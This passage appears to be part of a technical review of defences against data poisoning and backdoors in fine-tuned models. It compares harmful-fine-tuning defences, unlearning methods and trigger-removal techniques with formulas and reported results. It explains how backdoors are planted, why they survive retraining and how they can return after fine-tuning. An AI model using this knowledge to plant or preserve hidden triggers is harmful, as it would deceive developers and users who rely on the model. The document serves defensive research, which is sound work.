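Nguyen and colleagues describe two alternatives from 2025. SEAL trains a separate model to rank the customer's examples and fine-tunes on only the highest-ranked share. Like trimmed-loss training, it needs a cut-off, and the right cut-off depends on how much of the data is harmful. It also needs a new ranker for each dataset. CTRAP prepares the model so that harmful fine-tuning destroys its general abilities. This leaves an attacker with a useless model, but it might do the same to an honest customer whose data someone else had poisoned.

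Preference tuning has fewer defences of this kind, and Antibody's developers leave it to future work. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects for preference labels that are swapped at random. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, it replaces the loss for preferring answer A to answer B with

((1 − ε) × loss(A preferred) − ε × loss(B preferred)) / (1 − 2ε)

This weighted loss equals the loss on correct labels when averaged over the random swaps. With ε at 0.1, the recorded preference gets a weight of 1.125 and the opposite one a weight of −0.125.

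An attacker, however, chooses which labels to swap. In the backdoors that Sanderson and colleagues studied, the prompts with swapped labels contained a trigger. Nearly every label may be wrong among prompts with that trigger, even if only 1% are wrong overall. The correction would then slightly strengthen the poisoned preference, so it is better suited to careless labeling than to deliberate poisoning.

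### What happened when other teams reran the defences

The results for Antibody and PATCHER appear to come only from their developers, but both teams reran older defences for comparison. Vaccine trains a model to tolerate disturbances to its activations, and TAR trains against simulated attacks that it recalculates for each update. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers without and with each defence. Nguyen and colleagues ran the LoRA tests, and the full fine-tuning tests come from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*.

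| Defence | LoRA, Llama-2-7B | Full fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 33.6 → 40.9 | 51.1 → 64.3 |
| Booster | 33.6 → 19.0 | 51.1 → 54.9 |
| Lisa | 33.6 → 15.3 | not tested |
| TAR | not tested | 51.1 → 88.1 |

Vaccine made the average worse in both columns, although it helped in some other tests by Nguyen and colleagues, such as cutting Llama-2-7B's rate from 10.7% to 7.2% when only 5% of the maths data was harmful. Booster helped with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning, so a developer can't assume that a defence tested on one will work with the other. Lisa is the only one of the four that consistently helped both here and in the survey's separate rerun, though the benefit was much smaller in the survey's. TAR's result may be partly due to the PATCHER team's retraining, since the version that TAR's developers released for Llama3-8B did about as well as ordinary safety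 training. Teams promoting a new defence also have little reason to make rival defences perform as well as they can.

Li and colleagues, who had no defence of their own to promote, found in their survey that defences rarely carry over from one phase of fine-tuning to another. Besides running five cross-phase tests, they tried Vaccine and two other hardening methods against an attacker who edits the weights directly. Vaccine raised attack success from 21% to 40% in one case and cut it from 40% to 9.5% in another, but in the second case accuracy on a task with four possible answers fell from 32% to 13%, which is worse than guessing.

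Combining defences from different phases looks more promising. Nguyen and colleagues prepared models with Booster and then fine-tuned them with Lisa. Across three narrow tasks, harmful answers averaged 1.8% for Llama-2-7B, 1.7% for Qwen-2-7B and 2.7% for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 1.3%, 0.7% and 4.7% for Antibody. The two older methods together came close to Antibody on Llama and Qwen, and did better on Gemma. The team didn't test the combination on general instructions, where Antibody had struggled and Lisa alone had done best.

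## Can unlearning remove poison when every poisoned example is known?

The approximate unlearning methods that researchers have tested do not reliably remove poison. In the main study, the forget set contained every poisoned example, but none of eight well-known methods removed every kind of poison, and some ruined the model. If the poison entered during fine-tuning, retraining on the retain set works better, and a developer can usually afford it. Approximate unlearning matters more when the poison entered at a stage of training that costs too much to repeat.

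### How the main methods change the weights

Let θ be the model's weights, η the learning rate, L_R the average loss on the retain set and L_F the average loss on the forget set. The simplest method just continues ordinary training on the retain set:

θ ← θ − η∇L_R(θ)

where ∇ stands for the gradient. Taking out a few examples should barely move the best weights, so a little more training ought to find them. Noisy descent adds random noise to each of these updates. Two other variants change only the last few layers, one continuing from their current values and one resetting them to random values first. All four simply leave the poisoned examples out.

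Gradient ascent uses only the forget set, and reverses the direction:

θ ← θ + η∇L_F(θ)

This makes the model worse at reproducing the poisoned answers. Nothing limits how far the loss can rise, and nothing protects the model's other abilities. NegGrad+ adds that protection by combining ascent with descent. It minimises

βL_R(θ) − (1 − β)L_F(θ)

where β is between 0 and 1. At 0.999, the value in the main study, the ascent part has about a thousandth of the weight of the descent part.

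SCRUB treats the poisoned model as a fixed teacher and trains a student to imitate it selectively. The student minimises

average over the retain set of [KL(teacher ‖ student) + loss] − average over the forget set of KL(teacher ‖ student)

so it stays close to the teacher on retained examples and moves away from it on poisoned ones. This assumes that the teacher is worth imitating on the retain set, which is doubtful after untargeted poisoning.

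Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) involves no further training. It estimates how much each weight matters to a set of examples by averaging the squares of that weight's gradients. Call the result Fᵢ for the forget set and Dᵢ for the training data as a whole. If Fᵢ is greater than αDᵢ, SSD multiplies the weight by

min(λDᵢ / Fᵢ, 1)

and otherwise leaves it alone. The developer picks α and λ. With α at 10 and λ at 1, a weight with Fᵢ = 50 and Dᵢ = 2 shrinks to 4% of its value. SSD should work if the poison depends on weights that matter little to anything else.

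### Eight methods with all the poison in the forget set

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested these methods on ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, and on a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to judge 25,000 film reviews. They poisoned about 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data. Each unlearning method could use up to a tenth of the original training compute, because a method that needs nearly as much compute as retraining has little point.

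The team used four kinds of poison. An untargeted attack lowered the image classifier's accuracy, and a targeted one made it mislabel chosen images. A backdoor made GPT-2 misclassify reviews containing a certain word. The fourth kind was random noise, which did no harm but left a measurable trace.

These are the results for the image classifier, with 2.5% of the data poisoned in the untargeted attack and 1.5% in the noise test:

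| Method | Accuracy after untargeted attack | Noise trace (1% = none) | Accuracy in noise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 69.6% | 2.8% | – |
| Continued descent | 86.7% | 2.8% | 90.2% |
| Noisy descent | 10% | 1.5% | 87.3% |
| Last layers, continued | 63.8% | 2.7% | 90.2% |
| Last layers, reset | 43.3% | 2.6% | 88.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% | 1.8% | 62.1% |
| NegGrad+ | 10% | 2.4% | 85.0% |
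| SCRUB | 84.2% | No exact figure | No exact figure |
| Retraining | 89.2% | 1% | 89.9% |

Continued descent undid most of the untargeted attack. Accuracy reached 83.5% after two passes through the retain set and 86.7% after ten, which closed 87% of the gap to retraining. The same method typically failed against targeted poison and left the noise trace unchanged. This is probably because untargeted poison causes errors on ordinary images, which ordinary training corrects. A model with targeted poison already does well on ordinary images, so further training has little to correct.

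Changing only the last layers made the untargeted damage worse, probably because the earlier layers kept the distortions from the poison. Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ reduced the classifier's accuracy to 10%, which is chance level with ten classes. The attack could alter images without limit, which the team concedes may be unrealistic. Such extreme images may produce very large gradients, which would make ascent on them especially destructive. The paper's table also lists 10% for noisy descent, but this figure is less plausible because the caption names only the other two methods and noisy descent kept 87% accuracy in the noise test.

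Pawelczyk and colleagues' table shows that SCRUB raised accuracy from 69.6% to 84.2% after untargeted poisoning, although they conclude that it completely fails against such poisoning. It did slightly worse than plain gradient descent, perhaps because its teacher was the damaged model.

Gradient ascent had some effect against targeted poison in the image classifier, but it always lowered accuracy by well over ten percentage points. The attack had worked on only about 30% of the chosen images, so only those could be used to test unlearning.

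For GPT-2, the team reports backdoor results for six of the eight methods, and none removed the backdoor. After the team reset and retrained the last layers, GPT-2 had 0% accuracy and a 100% attack success rate. That success rate is little evidence of whether the backdoor remained, because the team measures success by how many of the target reviews the model misclassifies, and a model that gets everything wrong scores 100% with or without a backdoor.

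Earlier studies found that SSD could remove backdoors triggered by simple patterns on images. Pawelczyk and colleagues tried SSD with many settings against their noise poison, and none removed the trace. They attribute the difference to their poison being more adversarial.

### Measuring the trace that noise leaves

The noise test works as follows:

1. Pick some training examples and add random noise ξ to each input, keeping a record of it. Each number in ξ comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation ε. For text, the noise goes into the numbers that represent the tokens.
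2. Train the model on the altered data, then run the unlearning method with the noisy examples as the forget set.
3. Take the original, noise-free version of each example and calculate g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input (not the weights).
4. Calculate the score (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖).
5. Repeat step 4 with fresh noise that the model never saw, and find the threshold that only 1% of those scores pass. Then count how many of the real scores pass it.

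If the model retains no trace of the noise, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 1% pass the threshold. Training on a noisy image lowers the loss at that image, so the loss at the original image tends to slope in the direction of the noise, which shifts the average score away from zero. In one run, the average score was 0.346 away from zero before unlearning and 0.234 away after noisy descent, so about two-thirds of the shift remained. With a shift of 0.346, about 2.4% of scores pass the threshold instead of 1%.

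These signals are faint: the 2.8% in the table is about 21 of 750 noisy images, and chance would give seven or eight. The signal was even weaker on GPT-2. At a threshold that 10% of fresh scores pass, only 11.9% of the real scores passed before any unlearning, so the test had very little to measure.

Developers more often check unlearning with a membership test, which estimates whether an example was in the training set. The standard version flags an example if the model's loss on it is below a threshold, but a good model also has low loss on many examples it never saw. When Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed the test to wrongly flag 1% of unseen examples, it flagged barely more than 1% of the forget set, even before unlearning. Every unlearning method therefore appeared to pass, because the test could not detect the poison. Stronger membership tests require training hundreds of extra models,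 whereas the noise test needs one training run. Triantafillou and colleagues also consider membership tests on the forget set the wrong measure when the goal is to remove a behaviour, because the model may still have learned the behaviour from other examples.

The noise test requires adding noise to the data before training, so a developer can use it to choose an unlearning method but not to check a model that someone else has poisoned. It also detects any influence the noise still has on the model, even if that influence is harmless. An unlearning method could disable a backdoor and still leave a trace of the noise, so the attack success rate is a more direct measure of security.

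### Two explanations for the failures

Pawelczyk and colleagues first suggest that poison moves the weights further than clean examples do, so undoing the change takes more updates than the compute budget allows. They trained simple logistic classifiers on ResNet-18 features and measured how far the weights moved when they removed 384 poisoned images or 384 random clean ones. Removing the poison moved them much further. But distance can't fully explain the problem. The untargeted poison had lowered the neural network's accuracy by 20 percentage points, and continued descent recovered most of that loss within the budget.

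Their other suggestion is that poison moves the weights in directions that clean data cannot correct. A small linear model shows how this could happen. Suppose the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its loss is half the squared error. The gradient from one example is then

(prediction − correct answer) × (x₁, x₂)

Now suppose x₂ is 0 in every clean example, and poisoned examples with x₂ = 1 have pushed w₂ from 0 to 5. The gradient for w₂ on clean examples is the error times 0, so clean training never changes w₂. Predictions on clean inputs are unaffected, but x₂ acts as a backdoor trigger, and any future input with x₂ = 1 gets a prediction that is off by 5.

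To test the idea, the team built a linear regression task with 10,000 artificial examples and 1,000 features, 950 of which barely varied. The updates from clean data were nearly at right angles to the change needed to undo the poison.

This is a plausible explanation of why backdoors survive clean training, but the experiment gives it only weak support. The artificial data was designed with 950 almost empty directions, which made the result likely. The experiment also used untargeted poison, the kind that clean training nearly repaired in the neural network. The explanation applies only to methods that train on nothing but clean data. Ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB and SSD all use the poisoned examples, so their failures need a different explanation.

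### How ascent can move a model the wrong way

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, offer an explanation for why methods based on ascent can fail. The forget set and the retain set usually have a lot in common, so pushing the model away from one also pushes it away from the other. Their forget sets contained ordinary images rather than poison.

One study tested gradient ascent, alone and alternating with descent, on small image classifiers. For each setting, it compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most settings either barely changed the model or broke it. No setting achieved any unlearning on the forget set with the most influential images. Some settings worked on an easier forget set, but removing 0.2% of the data took about 25% as much compute as retraining.

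A few runs on just ten random images looked successful. To get that result in practice, a developer would have to know the right learning rate and when to stop. The researchers could identify those only by comparing with retrained models, and a developer who already has a retrained model doesn't need unlearning.

The theory starts from forget sets chosen at random. For a retrained model, the probability that its accuracy on the forget set F differs from its test accuracy by at least ε is no more than

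2 exp(−2|F|ε²)

With 750 forgotten examples, there is less than a 5% chance of a difference of five percentage points or more. A properly unlearned model should therefore still do well on these examples, but gradient ascent trains it to do badly on them.

An extreme case shows how wrong the direction can be. Suppose a classifier has one weight w, and every example, forgotten or retained, has the same feature and label. Each adds a loss of e^(−w), and a small penalty keeps w from growing forever. Original training and retraining both minimise

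e^(−w) + (λ/2)w²

With λ at 0.01, both end at w ≈ 3.39. Combining descent and ascent with equal weight gives

e^(−w) − e^(−w) + (λ/2)w²

The first two terms cancel, so only the penalty remains and w goes to 0, where the classifier is guessing. The correct response to the deletion request was to leave the model unchanged, so every step made it worse. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that the combined method also moves away from the retrained model in a range of less extreme cases, which stopping early can't fix.

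Further training on the retain set may not repair the model either. In another example, a developer wants a model to forget two of four identical positive points, and combines gradient ascent on those two with descent on the remaining points. The ascent cancels the descent on the other two positive points, so the model trains as if all four were missing and settles on a boundary that misclassifies them. This method gets 10 of the 12 remaining points right, while retraining gets 11. The worse boundary is a local minimum, so ordinary training may never move the model away from it.

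How much of this applies to poison depends on the label. Suppose the hotel classifier's poisoned reviews are angry ones labelled "positive". A retrained model would call them negative, so ascent moves the classifier toward the correct label. If the reviews are clean-label poison, they really are full of praise and a retrained model would also call them positive, so ascent teaches the classifier to misread praise.

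### A reported success with summarisation models

Ascent has worked much better against poison whose answers are plainly wrong. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) fine-tuned nine models of up to 13 billion parameters to summarise documents such as news stories and scientific papers. They poisoned 5% to 20% of the training summaries by reversing the sentiment, adding toxic language, changing a fact or skewing the portrayal of a social group. The attacks had no trigger.

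The defence first looks for training examples with an unusually large influence on the model and checks them for signs of poison. It then runs at most 50 steps of gradient ascent on the flagged examples. Every ten steps, it tests the model on 500 clean documents and returns to the previous checkpoint if the quality score has fallen below 95% of its original value.

With 10% of the data poisoned, the defence had an average "recovery rate" of 85.3%, compared with 70.0% for pruning and 100% for retraining. The score for overlap with reference summaries fell by only 0.004. Poisoning had also made the models copy more sentences from the source, and unlearning mostly reversed this, although no step of the defence targeted it. This is fairly good evidence that ascent removed more than the symptoms the researchers were checking for.

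Several differences help to explain why these results look so much better than those of Pawelczyk and colleagues:

- **The poison.** A hostile summary of a cheerful article is wrong on its face, so a retrained model would not write it and ascent pushes the right way. Pawelczyk and colleagues used subtler poison in their targeted and noise tests.
- **The compute.** Unlearning took 14 minutes and retraining 18, so the method used 78% of the time for retraining. Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed 10%.
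- **The stopping rule.** Frequent checks on clean documents prevented the collapse that ascent caused in the image classifier.
- **The measure.** The recovery rate counts how often the particular bad behaviour has disappeared, using tools such as a sentiment classifier. It doesn't compare the model's outputs with those of a retrained one.

The detection step also missed some of the poison, which left it out of the forget set. This makes the 85.3% more impressive but the 100% for retraining puzzling, because the retrained model should have been trained on the missed examples too. Perhaps Thota and Nilizadeh treated retraining as perfect by definition.

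For a small model, unlearning saves only four minutes, which is a poor reason to accept 85% recovery. Finding the poison takes 14 minutes with either method, so unlearning takes 28 minutes in total and retraining takes 32. These figures don't support the four- to sixfold saving mentioned in the paper's introduction. For the larger models, the paper reports a search for influential examples that takes about three hours, followed by about eight minutes of unlearning or several hours of retraining. Unlearning is more attractive there, especially if the developer has to repeat it.

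### Retraining as the standard

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for matching a retrained model. They use poisoning as a test case because retraining without the poison should also remove the behaviour the attacker wanted. They recommend measuring that behaviour directly, for instance by the trigger's success rate, and comparing it with the rate in a retrained model. If the unlearned model shows a behaviour that the retrained model lacks, that is a sign of remaining influence. Unlearning should also preserve the abilities that the retrained model has. They also recommend checking whether harmless fine-tuning brings the behaviour back, a risk that the survey *SoK* (2025) reports for ascent in particular.

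For poisoned fine-tuning data, comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one is often feasible, because only the fine-tuning run has to be repeated. The usual objection to this comparison is that nobody can retrain a very large model just to evaluate an unlearning method. Yoon and colleagues accept that researchers may need a substitute, such as a smaller model or a checkpoint from before the bad data arrived. A developer might still reasonably settle for less than equivalence to a retrained model. If a model reliably ignores the trigger and continues to do so after more training, it is safe from that backdoor even if its weights differ.

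### Newer tests on larger models

The models in the main study were already small and old when it first appeared in 2024. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and ResNet-18 has only about 11 million parameters. The results are good evidence that these methods can fail, but not of how often they fail in current language models. Newer studies of larger models mostly address different questions. *RapidUn* (2025), for example, tests unlearning on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but its forget set contains only about 40 of the 799 poisoned examples.

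*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It studied six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Their backdoors triggered behaviors such as switching language, writing in capitals or repeating a fixed sentence. To remove a backdoor, the team placed its trigger in ordinary text and trained the model to continue as if the trigger weren't there. Twenty updates suppressed the backdoor, with the trigger in only 1% of the training samples. At the paper's batch size, those updates used 20,480 samples, of which about 205 were corrected examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same amount of training on clean text alone left the backdoors intact.

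This fits the idea that clean data can't correct a change along a direction it doesn't contain. In the linear model above, an example with x₂ = 1 and the correct answer would give w₂ a gradient that starts moving it back towards zero. A developer who has found every poisoned example can often identify the trigger, and could keep it in the examples but replace the bad answers with good ones. Unlike ascent, training on these corrected examples gives the model a definite answer to learn, so the loss can't rise without limit.

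A model trained to ignore a trigger differs from one that never trained on the poison. Its backdoor might return, as some did in the *Sleeper Agents* replications, so a developer who repairs a model this way should test the trigger again after every further round of fine-tuning.

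## Can poison be removed when only some of it, or none, is known?

Some methods can remove a simple backdoor after the developer has found only a tenth of the poisoned examples, though most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. Retraining often fails because the model relearns the backdoor from the examples nobody found. A few methods need no poisoned training examples, but they work only if the developer knows the trigger or if the backdoor happens to resemble another one that the developer can remove.

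### Why retraining stops being the ideal

Suppose an attacker plants 500 poisoned reviews in the hotel classifier's training set and the developer finds 400 of them. Retraining without those 400 would count as exact unlearning, but it leaves 100 poisoned reviews in the retain set. Souly and colleagues used fewer than 100 poisoned examples to plant backdoors in fine-tuned language models, so the retrained classifier will probably have the backdoor too. Unlearning methods that keep training on the retain set, such as continued descent and SCRUB, have the same weakness.

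Goel, Prabhu and colleagues named and formalised this problem in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024). Their target is a model that never trained on any of the poison, including poison the developer hasn't found. They assume the found examples are typical of the rest, as they would be if the developer had carefully inspected a random sample of the data. This assumption matters because, as Triantafillou and colleagues note, an incomplete forget set doesn't uniquely specify the behaviour to remove. If all 400 reviews the developer found are about hotels in Paris, the developer can't tell from them whether the trigger also works for hotels elsewhere.

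In the main backdoor tests, Goel and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training images (500 of 50,000 on CIFAR-10). Retraining did not help when the developer knew fewer than 80% of the poisoned images, and even 80% was not enough. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also reports that existing methods quickly get worse below 80%.

That percentage probably doesn't hold in general. If a backdoor needs a roughly constant number of poisoned examples, whether removal works depends on how many the developer misses, and missing 20% means missing 100 out of 500 but 1,000 out of 5,000. Goel and colleagues saw similar trends with only 100 poisoned images, where a developer who finds 80% misses 20. The number that a developer can safely miss may therefore be very small.

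### Working from a tenth of the poison

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which shrinks the weights that are unusually important to the forget set, removed the backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned images known. It can succeed where retraining fails because it doesn't train on the retain set, which still contains the 450 undiscovered poisoned images. It uses that set only to estimate each weight's average importance, and the undiscovered images are less than 1% of the data averaged.

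However, SSD lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about nine percentage points on CIFAR-10 and three on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. It also failed completely on a second problem, in which the team labelled half of the training set's cats as dogs and half the dogs as cats. The backdoor relied heavily on a few weights, some of which mattered around 800 times as much to the forget set as to the other data. With the swapped labels, that ratio stayed below 200 for every weight. The damage was spread over too many weights for SSD to pick out. Retraining did better on this problem, and it improved steadily as the developer found more of the swapped labels.

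Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, made two changes to SSD to reduce the loss of accuracy. The first concerns how it estimates a weight's importance. If SSD wrongly puts a weight's importance to the whole dataset at almost zero, it can shrink a weight that the model needs. Potion instead estimates importance as

average of |∂‖f(x)‖ / ∂θᵢ| over the examples x

where f(x) is the model's output and θᵢ is the weight. This measures how much a small change in the weight alters the size of the output. An earlier variant of SSD used the square of ‖f(x)‖, which produced more extreme values.

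The other change tells the developer when to stop. The obvious warning sign of damage is falling accuracy on the retain set, but this is misleading when the retain set contains undiscovered poison. Removing the backdoor makes the model disagree with the false labels on those examples, which looks like damage. Potion therefore watches only the poison that the developer has found, and makes SSD gradually more aggressive until

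share of found poison given the attacker's label ≤ 0.2 × the original share

If the model originally gives all 50 known examples the attacker's label, the search stops when the model gives that label to 10 or fewer. The limit is above zero because some poisoned images really do belong to the attacker's class (about a tenth of them in a dataset with ten classes), and the model should keep classifying those as before.

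On the benchmark from Goel and colleagues, Potion cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 percentage points to 1.41 and removed more of the poison. The table shows how often each model classified triggered images correctly, as a percentage of the result for a model retrained without poison. The middle two columns are averages over tests in which the developer had found between 10% and 100% of the poison.

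| Trigger and data | No unlearning | Retraining without the found poison | Potion | Potion with one known example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 18% | 41% | 94% | 68% |
| Fixed pattern, small photo dataset | 13% | 26% | 97% | 72% |
| Faint wave across the image, same dataset | 14% | 26% | 81% | 24% |
| Pattern in a varying corner, same dataset | 56% | 65% | 98% | No effect |
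| Fixed pattern, 1,000 classes of photo | 11% | 40% | 71% | 38% |

For comparison, SSD scored 83% in the first row. Potion took about 11 seconds on CIFAR-10, while retraining took 141, so Potion's advantage doesn't come from extra computation.

The results for a single known example are striking but sensitive to the search settings. In the first row, the figure varied from 50% to 81% depending on how large a step the search took each time. The wave was hardest to remove, possibly because it blends into the whole picture. A trigger based on writing style might be difficult for a similar reason, but Schoepf and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

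None of these tests included clean examples that the developer had mistaken for poison, though real detectors make such mistakes. For example, about 7% of the examples flagged in Thota and Nilizadeh's summarisation defence were clean. Goel and colleagues also leave open what happens when the attacker designs the poison with the unlearning method in mind.

### Gradient ascent can leave the trigger active

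Even if the attack success rate falls to zero, the trigger may still change the model's answers. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, argue that gradient ascent can shift a trigger from the attacker's chosen label to another wrong one. A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities. For a poisoned example with the attacker's class a, a step of ascent pushes the scores in these directions:

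- the score of class a falls by η(1 − pₐ)
- the score of every other class k rises by ηpₖ

where p is the current probability of each class and η is the step size. The class that gains most is whichever other class was already the most probable, which may not be the correct one.

Suppose a news classifier is given a football report containing the trigger and assigns probabilities of 0.90 to Business (the attacker's choice), 0.07 to World, 0.02 to Sport and 0.01 to Technology. With η at 1, the push on the scores is −0.10 for Business, +0.07 for World, +0.02 for Sport and +0.01 for Technology. Repeating this could train the model to output "World" whenever the trigger appears. The attack success rate would then be zero, but the report would still be misclassified.

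When there are only two classes, pushing a model away from the wrong label pushes it towards the right one. This explains why SCRUB, which also pushes the model away from its old answers, worked well in Goel and colleagues' test on medical images with two labels. But ascent can still go too far. In one of Chapagain and colleagues' tests on film reviews, BERT labelled only 3.6% of triggered negative reviews as positive after a stabilised form of ascent, which counts as success by the usual measure. However, it got 15% of all triggered reviews wrong, compared with about 11% for a model retrained on clean data. Most of its errors must therefore have been positive reviews labelled as negative.

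Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning (TICU) trains the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. It first uses the clustering filter CUBE to find likely poison, then estimates the trigger from words, phrases or sentence structures that are unusually common in it. Next, it adds the estimated trigger to clean examples and fine-tunes on the pairs. The loss is

ordinary loss on clean text + KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p) + 0.1 × (1 − cos(h, h′)) + 0.05 × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

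Here p is the model's output probabilities without the trigger, q is its output probabilities with the trigger, and h and h′ are the corresponding internal representations. The current weights are θ, and the weights before the repair are θ₀. The two KL terms penalise differences between p and q, the next term penalises differences between h and h′, and the last term limits how far the weights move from θ₀.

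This avoids the problem with ascent because the answer to the clean version of the text gives the model a target for where the probability should go. A standard inequality also limits a trigger's remaining effect. If KL(p ‖ q) is at most ε, adding the trigger can change the probability of any set of classes by at most √(ε/2), so an ε of 0.02 allows a shift of at most 10 percentage points. The limit applies only to text and triggers for which the divergence is that small, so it guarantees nothing about a trigger that the filter missed.

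Chapagain and colleagues compared TICU with the strongest of several existing methods in 45 settings, covering five language models, three classification tasks and three attacks. The main measure was how close each method brought accuracy on triggered text to that of a retrained clean model, and TICU came closer in 30 settings. In one test on Llama-2 7B, the gap was 0.4 percentage points for TICU and 12.1 for the best alternative, although the alternative's results varied a lot between runs.

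TICU was less effective at preventing the result the attacker wanted. In fewer than half of the settings, it left fewer triggered inputs flipped to the attacker's label than the strongest alternative did. The poison also still had a large effect in one test on Mistral 7B, where the trigger was a rare sentence structure. Accuracy on triggered news stories was 47% after TICU, compared with 79% for a retrained model, and the alternative did no better. The team didn't measure how much of the poison CUBE had found, so it is unclear whether detection or repair failed.

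All of these tasks have a fixed list of labels. TICU's central idea should also work for models that write text, because Bouger and colleagues had already suppressed backdoors by training models to continue as if a known trigger weren't there. The harder part is estimating the trigger when the poisoned answers are fluent and the developer has found only a few of them.

### Subtracting the effect of poison without the training data

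A company that downloads a model usually has none of its training data, so it can't compile a forget set. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, propose a repair for this case, called CUTS. The company still has to know what kind of corruption to imitate. For a backdoor, that means knowing both the trigger and the attacker's label, perhaps from an incident after release. The method has four steps:

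1. Collect a small stand-in set of similar inputs and corrupt all of them in the suspected way.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on this set. Call the original weights θ and the new ones θ′.
3. Calculate the direction of the change, τ = θ′ − θ.
4. Move the original model in the opposite direction: θ_new = θ − ατ.

The number α sets the strength of the repair. For a backdoor, CUTS tests a range of values and uses the smallest that lowers the attack success rate on the stand-in set to 1% or less.

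Suppose a model has two weights, (3, 2), and the second carries most of the backdoor. Fine-tuning on the stand-in set changes them to (3.1, 2.5), so τ is (0.1, 0.5). With α at 4, the repaired weights are (2.6, 0). The first weight also changes because τ only approximates the direction of the backdoor.

CUTS relies on the assumption that training on a mixture of clean and corrupted data adds two roughly separate changes to the weights. If so, subtracting the change from the corrupted data leaves the other mostly intact. Earlier research suggests that this assumption is more accurate for extensively pre-trained models.

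The backdoor tests used CLIP, an image model with such pre-training, and poisoned 2% to 20% of its fine-tuning data. The score was accuracy on clean images multiplied by the share of triggered images that did not get the attacker's label. CUTS averaged 90.3, close to the 94.5 of a model trained without poison. Fine-tuning on clean versions of the stand-in images scored zero because the backdoor still worked every time. Subtracting a random direction of the same size also scored zero, so the choice of direction matters.

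Potion averaged only 54.5 in these tests. Its accuracy fell sharply at higher poisoning rates, to about 10% on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing. The comparison may be unfair to Potion, because Schoepf and colleagues' version estimates how much each weight matters to the whole training set, and CUTS is designed for cases where nobody has that set.

CUTS can also reduce the damage from wrong labels. With 40% of CIFAR-10's labels replaced at random, it raised CLIP's accuracy from 76.2% to 95.5%, compared with 98.5% for training on only the correctly labelled examples. A smaller network without pre-training improved only from 60.0% to 65.8%, and fine-tuning it on clean images worked better (69.2%). Clean fine-tuning also beat CUTS, by 71.6% to 69.3%, for a pre-trained model on a large clothing dataset with naturally occurring mistakes. A company that can get correct labels should therefore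 try ordinary fine-tuning first for careless labelling, but not for a backdoor.

Mozafari and colleagues tested only image classifiers and one kind of trigger. Fine-tuned language models start from extensive pre-training, which should help, but nobody has shown that a backdoor affecting free-text answers lies along a direction as easy to subtract.

### Removing one backdoor can suppress others

A developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger might still suppress the backdoor by removing a different one. Bouger and colleagues studied models with eight backdoors, two of each of four kinds, each with its own trigger. The backdoors made a model switch to French or German, describe something positively or negatively, write in capitals or lower case, or output one of two fixed sentences. The team trained separate copies of each model to ignore one trigger each, then tested all the other triggers.

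In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that changed capitalisation also suppressed the French one. Most of these effects ran in both directions, except with the fixed-sentence backdoors. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others, but the fixed-sentence backdoors still worked almost every time after the team removed other kinds. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed-sentence backdoors may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism.

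The backdoors survived the control run on clean text, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the effect. Suppression was stronger when more of the training samples contained the trigger to be ignored, and when the learning rate was higher.

To explain which backdoors affect each other, the team compared where each removal changed the model. They first measured how much the activations of each component (an attention head or a feed-forward block) changed on text containing a given trigger. Writing dₗ(i) for the average change in component l after removal i, the distance between two removals is

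distance(i, j) = sum over components of |dₗ(i) − dₗ(j)|

Suppose that removing the French backdoor changes three components by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and removing the German one changes them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 on the same text. The distance between the two removals is 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3. If removing a fixed-sentence backdoor changes the components by 0, 0.1 and 0, its distance from the French removal is 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.9. The German removal is closer to the French one, so it should be more likely to suppress the French backdoor.

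The measurements fit this idea well. A backdoor usually kept working until the distance fell below a certain level, then weakened sharply. The average rank correlation between the distance and the remaining attack success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models, and about 0.7 in the two Gaperon models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together.

These correlations probably make the explanation look stronger than it is. Many of the data points are successive steps of the same training run, during which both numbers tend to fall. The distance also compares only the size of the changes, so two removals that push a component in opposite directions can look identical. And a developer can't use the distance to predict whether an unknown backdoor will disappear, because calculating it requires text with the backdoor's trigger and a model from which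 someone has already removed the backdoor.

### Planting backdoors in order to remove them

Bouger and colleagues propose using this effect as a defence. A developer would plant backdoors with known triggers during pre-training and later train the model to ignore them, in the hope that any unknown backdoors would disappear too. Someone who downloads a suspect model could also plant backdoors in it and then train it to ignore them.

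The closest test so far used the Gaperon models, whose developers had planted French and German backdoors during pre-training. Bouger and colleagues later added a lower-case backdoor to the 8-billion-parameter version. When they removed it, the two older backdoors also weakened. Removing one backdoor can therefore weaken another from an earlier stage of training, but the team already knew the triggers and could see which removal worked.

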